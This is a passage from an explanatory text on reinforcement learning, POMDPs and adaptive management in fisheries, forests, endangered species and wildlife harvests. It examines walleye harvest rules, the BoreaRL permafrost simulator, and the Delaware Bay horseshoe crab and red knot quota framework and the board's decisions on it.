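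People may also carry out a policy differently from the way the simulator does. Lau, Reed and Gold (2026), in *Accounting for human implementation uncertainties*, include this problem in their search for robust urban water supply plans. The problem is more basic on the Nile, because the simulation lets one policy control dams in three countries, but Ethiopia decides how to run the GERD and Egypt decides how to run the High Aswan Dam. A policy on the Pareto front may still leave one of them worse off than if it ran its own dam without an agreement. An analyst could estimate each country's results without cooperation and exclude policies that would leave any country worse off than that, since its government would have an obvious reason to reject them.

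## Simulation experiments on fisheries, forests and endangered species

Simulators of living populations depend more on their authors' judgement than reservoir simulators do, and they include longer delays. In one fishery simulator, anglers value only fish more than ten years old, and in a forest simulator, planting decisions affect frozen ground decades later.

### Harvest rules for an erratic fish

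In about 30 lakes in Alberta, Canada, managers limit anglers' total harvest of walleye, a freshwater fish. A lake can produce ordinary numbers of young walleye for decades and then 10 to 30 times as many in a single year. Montealegre-Mora, Boettiger and colleagues (2024) simulated such a population in *Using machine learning to inform harvest control rule design* to see whether reinforcement learning could improve on the rules that fisheries already use.

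Their simulator tracks 20 age groups. Each year has a 2.5% chance of a bumper crop of young, so a run of 1,000 years contains about 25 of them. The manager can't see the age groups. A net survey estimates the total weight of the stock, its *biomass*, with a typical error of 10%, and the manager then decides what share of the catchable fish to harvest. The researchers tried three objectives, one at a time:

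- *Total catch* adds up the weight of all fish caught.
- *Steady catch* raises each year's catch to the power 0.6 before adding. Two catches of 1 score 2, while a catch of 0 followed by a catch of 2 scores only 1.5.
- *Trophy catch* counts only fish older than ten.

The simplest rule harvests the same share of the fish every year. Canada's default precautionary rule stops fishing below one biomass threshold and raises the share linearly up to a second threshold. A third rule has the same shape, but a computer search chose its thresholds and maximum share. For comparison, the researchers trained two neural networks with Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), the method used for the simulated dam in *Gym4ReaL*. Each network trained for 6 million simulated years, which took just under two hours. Both received the biomass estimate, and one also received the average weight of the fish in the survey.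 The table shows average scores over 500 runs.

| Harvest rule | Total catch | Steady catch | Trophy catch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best constant share | 237 | 401 | 96 |
| Canada's default rule | 229 | 365 | 91 |
| Thresholds chosen by search | 253 | 402 | 89 |
| Learned, sees biomass | 250 | 402 | 93 |
| Learned, sees biomass and average weight | 249 | 391 | 127 |

The learned policies did no better than the threshold rule on total catch. Very different policies also produced nearly the same total. One called for fishing in bursts, while the constant rule took 13% every year and yielded only about 6% less than the best total. Montealegre-Mora and colleagues conclude that managers have room to pursue other aims even where the law requires them to maximise yield.

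When the objective was a steady catch, every rule except Canada's default settled close to harvesting a constant share of 12% or 13%. Adding average weight to the learned policy's inputs made it slightly worse, because errors in the weight measurements made its harvests fluctuate. Since a policy can ignore extra information, training must not have found the best one.

The exception was trophy fishing, where the network given the average weight of the fish scored 32% more than the best simple rule. After an unusually large generation is born, small fish fill the survey nets and the average weight drops. The network then stopped fishing until that generation was 10 to 15 years old, and took about 75% of the catchable fish in a short burst. A biomass estimate alone isn't enough for this strategy, because many small fish can weigh as much as a few large ones. Without the weight data, the learned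 policy did worse than taking a constant share of the fish.

The experiment doesn't separate the benefit of learning from the benefit of knowing the average weight of the fish. Nobody tested a simple rule that used average weight, such as closing the fishery until the average fish reaches a certain size, which might capture much of the gain. Carl Walters, one of the researchers, had already shown in 1969 that pulse fishing can be optimal when fishers can't avoid catching fish of all ages. Still, the network learned to fish in pulses without being programmed to, and it found a good rule with two inputs even though such rules have no standard form.

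The score gives every year equal weight, so it doesn't penalise a long closure followed by one very good season, which anglers might not like. In *Reinforcement Learning Informs Harvest Control Rule Design in Complex Fishery Settings*, the Quantitative Fisheries Center summarises the project as showing that learned policies did better when objectives were more complex, which is a broad conclusion to draw from one complex objective.

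### Quotas under measurement error

All the walleye rules, including the neural networks, responded only to the latest survey. In *Resolving the measurement uncertainty paradox in ecological management*, Memarzadeh and Boettiger (2018) studied what a manager can gain by also using earlier surveys.

In a simple fishery model with perfect measurements, the best policy is *constant escapement*. The manager leaves a fixed number of fish in the water, roughly the number at which the stock grows fastest, and lets fishers take the rest. If there are fewer fish than that, the fishery closes. William Reed proved in 1979 that, under fairly general conditions, random good and bad years don't change the target.

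In 1986, Colin Clark and Geoffrey Kirkwood added measurement error to a fishery model and reached the strange conclusion that managers who know less about the stock should harvest more. To make the problem solvable, they had assumed that managers learn exactly how many fish remain at the end of each season. Memarzadeh and Boettiger point out that this assumption removes most of the error, and instead treated the problem as a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), using the point-based solver SARSOP.

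They illustrate the difference with a stock that surveys have put at 51, 54, 49 and 51% of the largest population its habitat can support. The next survey gives 75%. With a target of 50%, constant escapement raises the quota from 1% to 25%. A manager who remembers the earlier surveys would suspect an error. If the manager had expected 51% and trusted that forecast as much as the new survey, the best estimate would be halfway between them, at 63%, and constant escapement would allow a quota of 13%.

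The simulations compared three strategies on the same stock, with 100 runs at each level of measurement error: constant escapement, the POMDP policy, and, similar to common US practice, harvesting at 80% of the rate that gives the maximum sustainable yield. Growth varied randomly by 15% a year, and catches lost 5% of their value for each year of delay.

With perfect measurements, constant escapement and the POMDP policy performed almost identically. The 80% rule left fewer fish than either because it allowed fishing to continue when the stock was low. With a 15% measurement error, constant escapement did worst, and the stock died out in many runs. An underestimate reduces that year's catch, but a series of overestimates can destroy the stock permanently. The POMDP policy kept the stock near its most productive size and earned about as much as the best policy did with perfect measurements.

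The discounted value of catches under the 80% rule barely fell as measurement error increased, even though the average stock declined. Collapses usually came late, when discounting had made the lost catches almost worthless, so a manager who looked only at discounted income would have missed the problem.

The comparison is somewhat unfair to the simpler strategies, which treated each survey as exact. Constant escapement based on an average of recent surveys would be a better test, since real stock assessments combine many years of data. Some of the POMDP policy's advantage probably comes from using past surveys, which a manager can do without solving a POMDP. On the other hand, the simulated errors were mild. Memarzadeh and Boettiger cite an estimate of about 36% for the typical error in real stock assessments.

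They also calculated what each strategy would have recommended for two real fisheries, Argentine hake and European plaice. Actual catches almost always exceeded all three recommendations. When hake recovered slightly in 1995, constant escapement called for an immediate increase in the catch, while the POMDP policy was more cautious. Actual fishing had already shaped the stocks used in these calculations, so the results can't show whether hake would have recovered under a different strategy.

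### Quotas that weigh 21 objectives

In *Optimising harvest strategies over multiple objectives and stakeholder preferences*, Dowling, Dichmont and colleagues (2020) began by asking stakeholders what they wanted, which neither of the previous two fishery studies did. They studied the line fishery of Australia's Great Barrier Reef, where commercial crews, charter boats and recreational anglers catch coral trout, red-throat emperor and more than 100 other species. Workshops with about 20 people produced 21 usable objectives, including profits, risk to threatened species, fairness between regions and willingness to obey the rules. A survey of 110 stakeholders was then used to weight the objectives.

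The researchers scored each objective from 0 to 1 as a function of the catch, then simulated 25 years of quotas. In each year, the program took these steps:

1. For each stakeholder group, find the quotas that maximise the weighted sum of the 21 scores under that group's weights.
2. Score those quotas under every other group's weights, as a fraction of the best that group could get.
3. Choose the quotas with the highest average across groups, or those with the highest minimum. The researchers call the second choice the "minimum whinge".

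Choosing the quota with the highest average mostly favoured the preferences of charter and recreational fishers. The minimum-whinge rule, which is meant to protect the least satisfied group, more often selected the quotas preferred by quota owners, commercial fishers and fish processors, and it allowed a larger catch of red-throat emperor.

When the program could set quotas for both commercial and charter boats, it raised the red-throat emperor catch about twentyfold, to around 6,000 tonnes a year. Profits reached their targets, while the scores for threatened species and for wider ecological risk fell to zero. A weighted sum allows higher profits to offset such losses, and a minimum level for those two scores would have prevented this. The catch may also be unrealistic, because crews can't easily catch 20 times as much of one species without catching more of the others.

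Quotas also swung widely, especially in the first five years. Dowling and colleagues explain that the program optimised each year separately and had "no sense of consequence". In MDP terms, its discount factor was zero, although the targets for fish biomass partly accounted for the future. Many combinations of coral trout and red-throat emperor were also about equally profitable, so the program kept switching between them. The researchers recommend planning over several years and using fewer objectives.

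The reef simulation also assumes that managers know the fish stocks exactly, and the researchers had to invent formulas for many of the social objectives. It is therefore more useful as a warning about how to combine objectives than as advice on quotas for the reef.

### Carbon and permafrost in northern forests

Forest managers in the far north face a conflict between two climate goals. Dense conifers absorb a lot of carbon, but their dark canopies also absorb heat, which can thaw the frozen soil beneath them and release the carbon stored there. However, conifers also catch snow before it reaches the ground, which exposes the soil to cold winter air, while leafless deciduous trees let a deep, insulating layer build up.

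In *BoreaRL*, Dsouza, Ofosu and colleagues (2025) built a simulator of the flows of energy, water and carbon in a forest. Each run lasts 50 years. Every year, the agent changes tree density by up to 100 stems per hectare and chooses a target share of conifers. It receives one reward for carbon and another for keeping the deep soil cold. The second reward counts warming 2.5 times as much as cooling because thaw is often irreversible. In the harder version of the task, the site and weather differ in every run, and a single policy has to work for any weights on the two rewards.

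The agents learned to store carbon but did little to protect the permafrost, even when that was their only objective. Agents trained only on carbon improved quickly and raised the density to about 1,280 stems per hectare, while those trained only on permafrost hardly improved and stayed near 1,000. Dsouza and colleagues warn that the lower density may reflect a failure to learn, so it isn't good evidence that sparse forests protect permafrost.

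They attribute the difference to the two signals. Growing trees add carbon every year, so an agent soon sees the result of planting. Soil temperature depends on the balance of heat over the seasons, responds late and varies with the weather, which makes credit assignment much harder. When an agent learns both objectives together, the clear carbon signal dominates its updates. The heavier penalty for warming explains little of the difference, because two versions of the permafrost reward without that penalty were almost as hard to learn.

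Giving objectives equal weight in the reward therefore doesn't guarantee that they influence training equally. A council could put half the weight on permafrost and receive a policy mostly unaffected by it, and couldn't detect the problem by looking at the weights.

Choosing where to train helped a great deal. Before each training run, a small neural network scored the site, and the agent trained there only if the score passed a threshold that changed with the agent's performance. The scoring network had fixed random weights, so it ranked the sites in a consistent order but used no learned information about forests.

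| Method | Average reward | Hypervolume |
|---|---|---|
| PPO on selected sites | 8.5 | 84.3 |
| PPO on all sites | 4.7 | 23.6 |
| Expected-utility policy gradient on all sites | 1.7 | 14.2 |
| Keep 1,000 stems per hectare | 4.3 | 20.6 |
| Move to 100% conifers | 4.1 | 21.4 |
| Leave the density alone | −2.5 | 11.3 |

The agent that trained on selected sites kept moderate densities and mixed species, while the one that trained on all sites favoured dense conifers. Dsouza and colleagues think that the conflict between objectives is so strong at some sites that it destabilises learning. Skipping these sites lets the agent learn how to keep the soil cold elsewhere.

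The improvement is large, but the researchers trained only one agent per method in this version of the task. The averages cover 100 simulated episodes for each setting of the weights, so they show how a trained policy performs across different sites but not how much results would vary between training runs. An agency would also need to know how the policy performs on the trap sites, since it must manage forests even when they are hard to learn from.

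The hypervolumes of the simple rules also need careful interpretation, because each rule is a single policy, whereas the learned methods can offer a different policy for every weight. A fairer simple baseline would be a set of rules with several target densities and conifer shares. Even so, PPO on all sites, with its range of policies, barely did better than one fixed rule.

### Sea otters and abalone

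In the otter and abalone problem described earlier, protecting the predator harms its prey. Chadès, Curtis and Martin's 2012 model of this problem follows the number of otters and ten age groups of abalone, and includes oil spills and poaching. The manager sees one of 21 levels of otters and one of 39 levels of abalone, which makes 819 possible observations.

Later papers describe the original objective in two ways. According to Siddique and colleagues, the reward was the smaller of two scores, one for each species. Dujardin and Chadès imply that it was a weighted sum. These descriptions could both be accurate if the weights scale the two scores before the program takes the smaller one.

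Siddique and colleagues replaced this reward with the generalised Gini rule, which gives the worse-off objective the larger weight. In their experiments, the weights were two thirds and one third. Three invented outcomes show how this differs from the minimum and from a plain average:

| Otters | Abalone | Average | Minimum | Gini rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.2 | **0.55** | 0.2 | 0.43 |
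| 0.7 | 0.35 | 0.53 | 0.35 | **0.47** |
| 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 | **0.4** | 0.4 |

The last outcome is best under the minimum rule, although a small loss for abalone would allow a large gain for otters. That exchange is acceptable under the Gini rule, but the first outcome, where abalone do badly, is not.

The original reward also differs from the Gini rule in timing, because it took the minimum at every step, while the Gini rule applies to long-run totals. Suppose otters score 1 and abalone 0 in one year, and the reverse in the next. The yearly minimums add up to 0, but both species have a total of 1, so the Gini rule gives 1. The yearly minimum has an advantage for wild populations because it penalises a crash that a good total can hide.

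Siddique and colleagues trained three standard algorithms and a fair version of each, 50 times. The fair versions produced a lower total density of animals than the standard ones, but a higher density of the scarcer species and much more equal densities overall. As expected, each version did better on the objective it was trained to maximise. The experiment doesn't show whether the Gini rule improves on the original minimum, because it compared the fair versions only with the standard ones, which maximised average density, and with a random policy.

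Reinforcement learning may not be necessary for this problem. Dujardin and Chadès had already solved a version of it exactly, using linear programming with their reference point method. Comparing the learned policies with that exact solution would show how far they fall short of it. Later work by Siddique, Li and Cao on sets of fair policies would suit this problem better, because that work leaves the final choice to managers.

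### What the advantage depends on

The learned and POMDP policies improved most on the simple rules when they used information that those rules left out, such as fish size or past survey results. When the latest biomass estimate was enough to get close to the best score, as it was for total catch and steady catch, a well-tuned simple rule did just as well. A manager could first ask whether two situations that give the current rule the same inputs call for different actions. If they do, adding a measurement to the rule may help more than using a better algorithm.

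The size of the gain also depends on the baseline. For walleye, the same learned policies look quite different next to different rules:

| Compared with | Learned policy's advantage, total catch | Learned policy's advantage, trophy catch |
|---|---|---|
| Canada's default rule | 9% | 39% |
| Best constant share | 5% | 32% |
| Thresholds chosen by search | −1% | 43% |

A paper that compared reinforcement learning only with Canada's default rule could have reported a 9% gain in total catch, although better thresholds produce the same gain. The 43% figure is misleading in the other direction. A threshold rule with both thresholds at zero is a constant share, so the best threshold rule can't score below the best constant share. The search must have missed the best threshold rule. Simple rules also need careful tuning, but researchers have less reason to spend time on them than on their own method.

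The simulator is harder to check than the baseline. The walleye networks were trained and tested in the same simulated lake, with the same chance of a bumper year. Memarzadeh and Boettiger gave every strategy the correct growth model. They did test one wrong assumption, using a POMDP policy that assumed a 15% measurement error when measurements were perfect, and it still performed almost as well as the best policy. Overestimating measurement error is therefore fairly safe in their model, but a wrong assumption about how fish reproduce could do much more damage.

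Interactions between species add to this risk. Hadjimichael, Reed and Quinn (2020), in *Navigating Deeply Uncertain Tradeoffs in Harvested Predator-Prey Systems*, found that classical assumptions in fisheries management can make the calculated trade-offs between economic and ecological goals severely unstable. They question whether such trade-offs can inform stakeholders' preferences. If a small change in how much otters are assumed to eat moves the whole Pareto front, a council's choice of policy from that front depends partly on that assumption. Analysts could show the council how the front moves under several plausible models, and test each policy in simulators other than the one that produced it.

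## Record of a running programme for horseshoe crabs and red knots

Each spring, red knots stop at Delaware Bay on the US Atlantic coast on their way to the Arctic and feed on the eggs that horseshoe crabs lay on the beaches. Fishers catch the crabs as bait for conch and eels. Medical companies also bleed crabs to make a test for bacterial toxins, and some of the crabs die.

The Atlantic States Marine Fisheries Commission (ASMFC), through which the coastal states manage shared fisheries, uses its Adaptive Resource Management framework to calculate bait quotas for the bay. The framework dates from 2009, and scientists revised it in 2021. It contains an explicit reward function and a harvest policy calculated from that function, so anyone can compare the calculated quotas with the decisions of the commission's horseshoe crab board.

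### From surveys to a quota

In MDP terms, the state is the number of male crabs, female crabs and red knots in the bay, and the action is the number of crabs of each sex that fishers may take. Two population models, one for each species, simulate how the populations then change. The models are linked because the number of crabs affects how well red knots survive and reproduce, as Saving Seafood describes.

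ASMFC's *Horseshoe Crab Adaptive Resource Management in the Delaware Bay Region* (2026), a presentation to the board, lists approximate dynamic programming as the optimisation method. This family of methods includes the fitted Q-iteration used for reservoirs. Here it produces a set of harvest functions, which give a quota for any combination of crab and bird numbers.

The yearly procedure has five steps:

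1. Analysts estimate the numbers of male and female crabs from trawl surveys and from records of landings, discards and biomedical deaths.
2. Biologists estimate the number of red knots from repeated sightings of marked birds.
3. Analysts enter these estimates into the harvest functions, which can return at most 500,000 males and 210,000 females.
4. They round any result below the maximum down to the nearest 25,000. ASMFC (2025) explains that this protects confidential data from the biomedical companies.
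5. The board adopts the result or sets a different quota.

For 2026, the framework used 2024 estimates of about 19.4 million female crabs and just over 46,000 red knots, and produced a recommended harvest of 500,000 male and 175,000 female crabs. A newer estimate of 54,000 red knots already existed, but the framework uses figures from two years before the fishing season, so it has the kind of observation delay described earlier.

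The crab estimates also have wide margins of error. According to ASMFC's *Proceedings of the Horseshoe Crab Management Board* (2026), one trawl survey recorded no newly mature females in 2022. The scientists concluded that the survey crew had probably mistaken them for immature ones, and the crew has since corrected its procedure. Because males should mature about a year before females hatched in the same year, the scientists used each year's newly mature males to estimate the next year's newly mature females. This method is sensible, but it means that part of the recent female estimate comes from counts of males.

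### What one year is worth

The reward combines two utilities, each on a scale from 0 to 1. ASMFC's *Recommendations for Reviewing Reward, Utility, and Harvest Policy Functions* (2025), a memo from the scientists who run the model, explains that harvest utility reaches 1 when the recommended harvest is worth as much as the two maximum quotas together. A female counts as two males, so the maximum is worth $500{,}000 + 2 \times 210{,}000 = 920{,}000$ males. Assuming that utility rises in proportion to value, a quota of $M$ males and $F$ females scores

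$$U^h = \frac{M + 2F}{920{,}000}$$

A quota of 500,000 males alone then scores 0.54. Adding 175,000 females raises the score to 0.92.

Red knot utility is zero until the population reaches about 90% of 81,900 birds, or roughly 73,700. It then rises in a straight line to 1 at 81,900. The annual reward, as given in ASMFC's *Committee Recommendations on Utility, Reward, and Harvest Policy Functions* (2026), is

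$$R_t = U^h_t + U^k_t + U^h_t\,U^k_t$$

where $U^k_t$ is the utility of the red knots. This is the same $x + y + xy$ rule used earlier to illustrate nonlinear utilities. Here it applies to each year separately, so the yearly rewards still add up and the Bellman equation works as usual.

| Quota | Reward with 46,000 red knots | Reward with 81,900 red knots |
|---|---|---|
| No harvest | 0 | 1 |
| 500,000 males | 0.54 | 2.09 |
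| 500,000 males and 175,000 females | 0.92 | 2.85 |
| 500,000 males and 210,000 females | 1 | 3 |

The two utilities have equal weights, so a bay with a full harvest and no birds scores the same as one with a recovered bird population and no harvest.

At the current population of about 46,000, the birds add nothing to the year's reward, and losing half of them would not change that year's reward. The threshold is also higher than the government's standard for recovery might require. The US Fish and Wildlife Service published recovery criteria for the red knot in 2023. The minimum population in the bay compatible with those criteria is between 40,750 and 66,000, and even 66,000 birds would have a utility of zero.

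The 81,900 figure comes from the original framework, where stakeholders used it to decide when female crabs should count as worth harvesting. The modellers who wrote the 2021 utility functions relied on their own interpretation of what stakeholders had said for the 2009 version. They had to turn those views into formulas somehow, but the people affected did not directly choose the resulting reward function.

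Harvest utility also depends on the recommended quota, whether or not fishers catch that many crabs. Demand for bait has been weak since about 2020, and catches have been well below the limits. In 2024, reported bait landings for the whole Atlantic coast were about 551,000 crabs, with the largest shares in Massachusetts and New York. A bay quota of 500,000 males still gets full credit, so the reward may overstate what fishers gain.

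### How future years can protect the birds

The harvest functions are chosen to give a high total reward over many simulated years. Birds that add nothing to the reward today can therefore still affect today's quota if protecting crabs now makes the bird population more likely to reach the target later.

Suppose the board forbids female harvest for ten years. The ban reduces the value of each year by $0.92 - 0.54 = 0.38$, or 3.8 in total without discounting. A year with 81,900 red knots and the recommended harvest of both sexes is worth 2.85, which is 1.92 more than the same harvest with 46,000 birds. The ban would therefore make up for the lost value if it brought the birds' recovery forward by two years.

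This protection depends entirely on the simulated biology. According to the scientists' memo, crab numbers in the simulations never fell far enough to affect red knot survival significantly. The recommended harvest of 175,000 females is also only 0.9% of the estimated female population. If leaving those crabs in the water hardly helps the birds, a ban gives up the harvest for almost no benefit, so the optimisation favours harvesting. The recommendation for 2026 was still below the maximum of 210,000, so the policy does limit the harvest slightly.

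If the harvest has no effect on the number of birds in the model, a larger harvest always scores higher, however much weight the birds are given. Increasing the weight on red knots might therefore change the recommended quota less than expected. A reward for the number of female crabs left in the bay would affect the quota more directly.

The birds also need a realistic chance of reaching the threshold. If no policy could raise the simulated population above 73,700, a further decline would not reduce the reward in any year, so the reward would provide no incentive to protect the birds.

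### Why the board has refused

The board adopted the revised framework in 2022 but has refused any female harvest since November of that year. The advice was the same for 2025 and 2026, and the board set the female quota at zero. It compensated Maryland and Virginia by raising their male quotas at a rate of two males per female.

In October 2025, the board set quotas of 500,000 males and no females for both 2026 and 2027. A proposal to include 2028 failed by 4 votes to 10, and the two-year plan then passed without opposition. John Clark of Delaware, who proposed the plan, argued that two years would give stakeholders time to revise the reward and a deadline for doing so. He said a third year would send the wrong signal to fishers, who had accepted restrictions for many years so that the crabs could recover. Carrie Kennedy of Maryland preferred three years for the added flexibility.

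Joe Cimino of New Jersey, which has banned bait harvest since 2008, supported the two-year plan. He described the model as the best available science and wanted to continue the discussion, but he did not promise to accept female harvest after the two years.

Conservation groups object to the model. SeafoodSource's *ASMFC proposes interim plan for male-only horseshoe crab harvesting* quotes Ben Levitan, a lawyer at the environmental group Earthjustice, calling the model "flawed" and its recommendations "risky". In SeafoodSource's *ASMFC bans female horseshoe crab bait harvest in Delaware Bay*, David Mizrahi of the New Jersey Audubon Society pointed out that many other marine animals depend on the eggs. The reward function doesn't include those animals.

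The two sides also describe the state of the birds differently. When the board accepted the revision, Defenders of Wildlife said that red knot numbers in the bay had fallen to a record low the previous spring. The programme estimates that the population has been fairly stable at 40,000 to 50,000 for the past ten years. Different counting methods may explain some of this disagreement.

Compass Resource Management, a consultancy that ASMFC hired to consult stakeholders, asked all of them to argue both for and against female harvest, whatever their own views. The arguments in favour were that:

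- the recommended harvest is a small share of the population;
- fishing families and related businesses would benefit;
- fishers have to sort out females and throw them back;
- a ban in the bay may move the harvest to other regions.

The last of these has become more pressing because New York is phasing out its harvest by 2029. The arguments against were that crabs already face habitat loss and climate change, that their eggs support other fish in the bay, and that a permanent ban would help businesses plan.

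Compass Resource Management's *Delaware Bay Horseshoe Crab Adaptive Resource Management Framework Stakeholder Engagement Final Report* (2026) also records conditions under which some participants might accept female harvest, including sustained growth in both populations and meeting the federal recovery criteria for red knots.

### What happened to the crabs and the birds

Supporters of the framework point to the crabs' recovery. The estimated number of females rose from a low of 3.8 million in 2006 to 19.4 million in 2024. The commission rated the bay's crab stock "neutral" in 2019 and "good" in 2024.

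The increase is encouraging, but it is weak evidence for the model's current recommendation. Regulators have banned female harvest in the bay for more than a decade, so most of it happened under a stricter policy. Opponents of female harvest could credit the ban with the increase, although analysts assume that some females from the bay are still taken for bait as part of Virginia's catch.

Comparisons with other regions don't show what effect the framework has had. Neither New York nor the southeastern states use it, and the crab stock is in poor condition in New York but good condition in the southeast. There is no second Delaware Bay to compare against, so nobody knows what would have happened there with fixed quotas or no bait fishery.

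The trend in red knots is even harder to interpret. Their numbers have changed much less than those of the crabs in recent years. The crabs may already have been plentiful enough that something else now limits the birds, as the model implies. Or the increase in crabs may not have led to many more eggs on the beaches. Some participants in the 2026 consultation criticised the model for leaving out the link between crab numbers and egg numbers, and asked for a working session on egg density.

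The ban also prevents the programme from learning how female harvest affects the birds, though allowing the recommended harvest might not reveal much either. Between 2023 and 2024, the estimated number of females fell by about 1.3 million, more than seven times the disputed harvest of 175,000, so the effect of that harvest on the birds would be almost impossible to detect in a single year. Measuring how crab numbers affect egg density, and how egg density affects the birds, seems more likely to resolve the disagreement than waiting for a pattern to appear in the two population totals.

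The record therefore can't show whether refusing female harvest helped the red knots, or how often other agencies overrule their models.

### Asking stakeholders for their values

The 2026 consultation was an attempt to get stakeholders' values directly from their representatives instead of relying on the modellers' interpretation. The fourteen representatives were three bait fishers, two bait dealers, two people from biomedical companies and seven from conservation and research organisations. After two online teaching sessions, they met for two days in January. They first answered each question individually online. The facilitators then showed everyone the answers, the group discussed the differences, and people could change their answers.

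The first question was how many males one female would be worth as bait over the next five years. The median answer among the five fishers and dealers was 2.65, compared with 2 in the current model. They explained that females are larger, bait more traps and work better for catching conch and eels. The two biomedical representatives said 1, because blood from both sexes is equally useful, but they agreed to the higher figure since the formula concerns only bait.

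Seven conservation representatives rated their satisfaction with different red knot population sizes, from zero to 152,900. They did this first in general terms and then for the year 2050, and thought the second set of ratings expressed their values better. The modellers then joined the median ratings at five population sizes into a new utility curve, which falls if the population drops below its current level and rises gradually if it grows. All eight people who answered the final poll on the curve accepted it.

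These changes could have unexpected effects. With a ratio of 2.65, the two maximum quotas are together worth 1,056,500 males:

| Value of one female | Utility of 500,000 males | Utility with 175,000 females added | Yearly cost of a female ban at 46,000 red knots, current curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 males | 0.54 | 0.92 | 0.38 |
| 2.65 males | 0.47 | 0.91 | 0.44 |

The new ratio therefore means that a female ban gives up more reward in the model. The new curve has two opposing effects. A decline from today's numbers would immediately reduce the reward, which favours caution. But because of the product term, each unit of harvest utility adds $1 + U^k$ to the reward, which favours harvesting. If the new curve gave the current population a utility of 0.3, for example, the same harvest would add 30% more reward than it does now. Which effect is stronger depends on how much the harvest affects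 the birds in the simulation, so the new curve may not lower the female quota, even if conservationists expect it to.

Each group also mainly set the values for its own objective. Fishers and dealers compared male and female crabs, and conservationists compared different numbers of birds. How much harvest a given number of birds is worth came up only in the discussion of the reward formula. Some participants wanted more weight on red knots, or new terms for habitat, other shorebirds or uncaught female crabs. The commission's scientists replied that any new term would need data, a model to predict it and a new peer review.

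In the end, ten of the 11 respondents accepted the existing formula, and one opposed it. The maximum quotas also stayed the same, although fishers and dealers had suggested raising them. Others thought the public should first come to trust the current limits.

### A threshold for stopping the harvest

The current harvest functions never reach zero, however few crabs or birds there are, because the modellers fitted them to simulations in which populations never came close to disappearing. Critics raised this in public comments on the 2021 revision. At very low numbers, the functions extrapolate beyond the simulations, so little evidence supports a positive quota.

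The January meeting asked for a safeguard but didn't choose a number. Members of two technical committees then each proposed a threshold, and the median was 7 million females. If the estimate fell below that, the recommended female harvest would be zero. They compared several reference points:

| Female crabs, millions | What the number represents |
|---|---|
| 3.8 | Lowest estimate, in 2006, and roughly where the number of young crabs starts to decline |
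| 7.0 | Proposed threshold |
| 7.8 | Predicted long-term population with no bait harvest |
| 11.2 | Threshold in the original framework |
| 12.7 | Average estimate for 2017 to 2024 |
| 19.4 | Estimate for 2024 |

Two participants initially opposed the threshold because the population would have to fall by about 63% before the harvest stopped, and they wanted a larger margin for errors in the estimates. The mistake in the 2022 trawl survey suggests this concern is reasonable. In a second vote, on the threshold as a near-term measure, all nine respondents accepted it, and some asked for a process to consider a higher one.

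The 2024 estimate of the crab population is two and a half times the long-term level the model predicts without any bait harvest. Either the number of crabs will fall a long way whatever the board does, or the model underestimates how many the bay can support. In the first case, the population could come close to the threshold for reasons unrelated to fishing. A ban at that point might still be wise, but the decline wouldn't prove that the earlier quotas had been too high.

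### Agreement on the values, disagreement on the advice

After reaching broad agreement on all these changes, participants voted on whether to support using the model's recommendations even if they included female harvest. Of the 11 participants, three endorsed this, five said they could accept it, and three opposed it. The opponents gave no reasons in the vote, but the presentation to the board listed a wish for more precaution, a desire to see a "thriving ecosystem" first, and disagreement with the underlying science.

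The scientists had predicted this problem in their 2025 memo, warning that public opposition went beyond the values in the model and that some people might still object to its population models after the values had changed. They also noted that some stakeholders attend workshops as part of their job, while fishers lose a day's work. The results show the main disagreements, but too few people voted to measure how common each view is in the wider public.

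The board received the consultants' report in May 2026. According to ASMFC (2026), it passed no motions but asked the modellers to make the recommended changes and test the new functions against the existing ones. According to the presentation, the modellers would have three to four months for this work. To adopt the results, the board would then have to draft an addendum to the management plan, collect public comments for 30 days and take a final vote.

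The male-only quotas apply through 2027. Including females before then would require a new model run. If the revision takes longer than planned, the board can continue to set male-only quotas through 2031.

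## Records of running programmes for duck hunting and a hydropower dam

The U.S. Fish and Wildlife Service has set duck seasons by adaptive harvest management since 1995, one of the longest records of the method in use. The agency normally follows the calculated policy, whereas Delaware Bay's horseshoe crab board has rejected part of its model's recommendations every year since 2022. In a much smaller programme at the R.L. Harris Dam in Alabama, stakeholders changed the river's flow in 2005 and monitored the results for 12 years.

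### The yearly cycle for ducks

The Service can't decide how many ducks hunters will shoot, because that also depends on the weather, the timing of migration and how often people go hunting. Instead it chooses a package of rules for each of four *flyways*, administrative regions that follow the birds' main migration routes. The U.S. Fish and Wildlife Service's *Adaptive Harvest Management* (2024), the report for the 2025 season, gives these packages for the Mississippi Flyway, with the share of adult male mallards that hunters would probably take:

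| Package | Season length | Daily limit: ducks / mallards / female mallards | Expected harvest rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closed | – | – | 0.9% |
| Restrictive | 30 days | 3 / 2 / 1 | 5.5% |
| Moderate | 45 days | 6 / 4 / 1 | 9.4% |
| Liberal | 60 days | 6 / 4 / 2 | 11.1% |

The rate is above zero even in a closed season because Canadians hunt the same birds. The cycle runs as follows:

1. In spring, survey crews count breeding ducks and the ponds they nest around.
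2. Analysts combine the counts with hunter questionnaires and with the numbered leg bands that hunters report, and update the population models.
3. Dynamic programming finds the best package for every combination of ducks, ponds and the previous year's package.
4. In autumn, the Service chooses the packages for the following year, after hearing from the councils of state agencies that represent the flyways.
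5. Analysts compare the next spring's count with the predictions.

Until about ten years ago, the Service waited for the spring count before setting that autumn's season. Now it decides a year ahead. The count from spring 2026 determines the season that opens in autumn 2027, and the effect on the breeding population will first show in spring 2028. Because the last package is still taking effect when the Service decides, analysts include it in the state, the standard way to handle delayed actions. The Service's simulations suggested that deciding earlier would do little harm to performance.

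Regulators base the general duck season in both the Mississippi and Central Flyways on mid-continent mallards alone. Mallards make up much of the harvest and have traditionally been a good guide to other species. The Pacific Flyway season is based on western mallards, and the Atlantic Flyway season is based on four other species. Optimising for all these populations together would be better in principle, since the birds mix during the hunting season, but the computation is still too large.

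### What the mallard models taught

The programme began with four models of the mid-continent mallard, which combined positions from two old disputes among duck biologists. The first was whether hunting deaths are *additive*, so that every duck shot means one fewer the next spring, or *compensatory*, so that up to a point hunters take ducks that would have died anyway. The second was how strongly crowding reduces breeding. Each model started with a weight of 0.25, and the programme updated the weights using Bayes' rule after every survey.

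The early weights were seriously flawed because the models overpredicted population growth by 11%. The U.S. Fish and Wildlife Service's *Adaptive Harvest Management* (2002) corrected this bias and changed how analysts updated the weights. A bias that all the models share can still favour one of them. Suppose unbiased models would predict 7.8 million ducks if hunting deaths are additive and 8.2 million if they are compensatory. If the count is 8.1 million, the compensatory model is closer. But if both predictions are 11% higher, at 8.7 and 9.1 million, the additive model is closer, only because it predicted fewer ducks.

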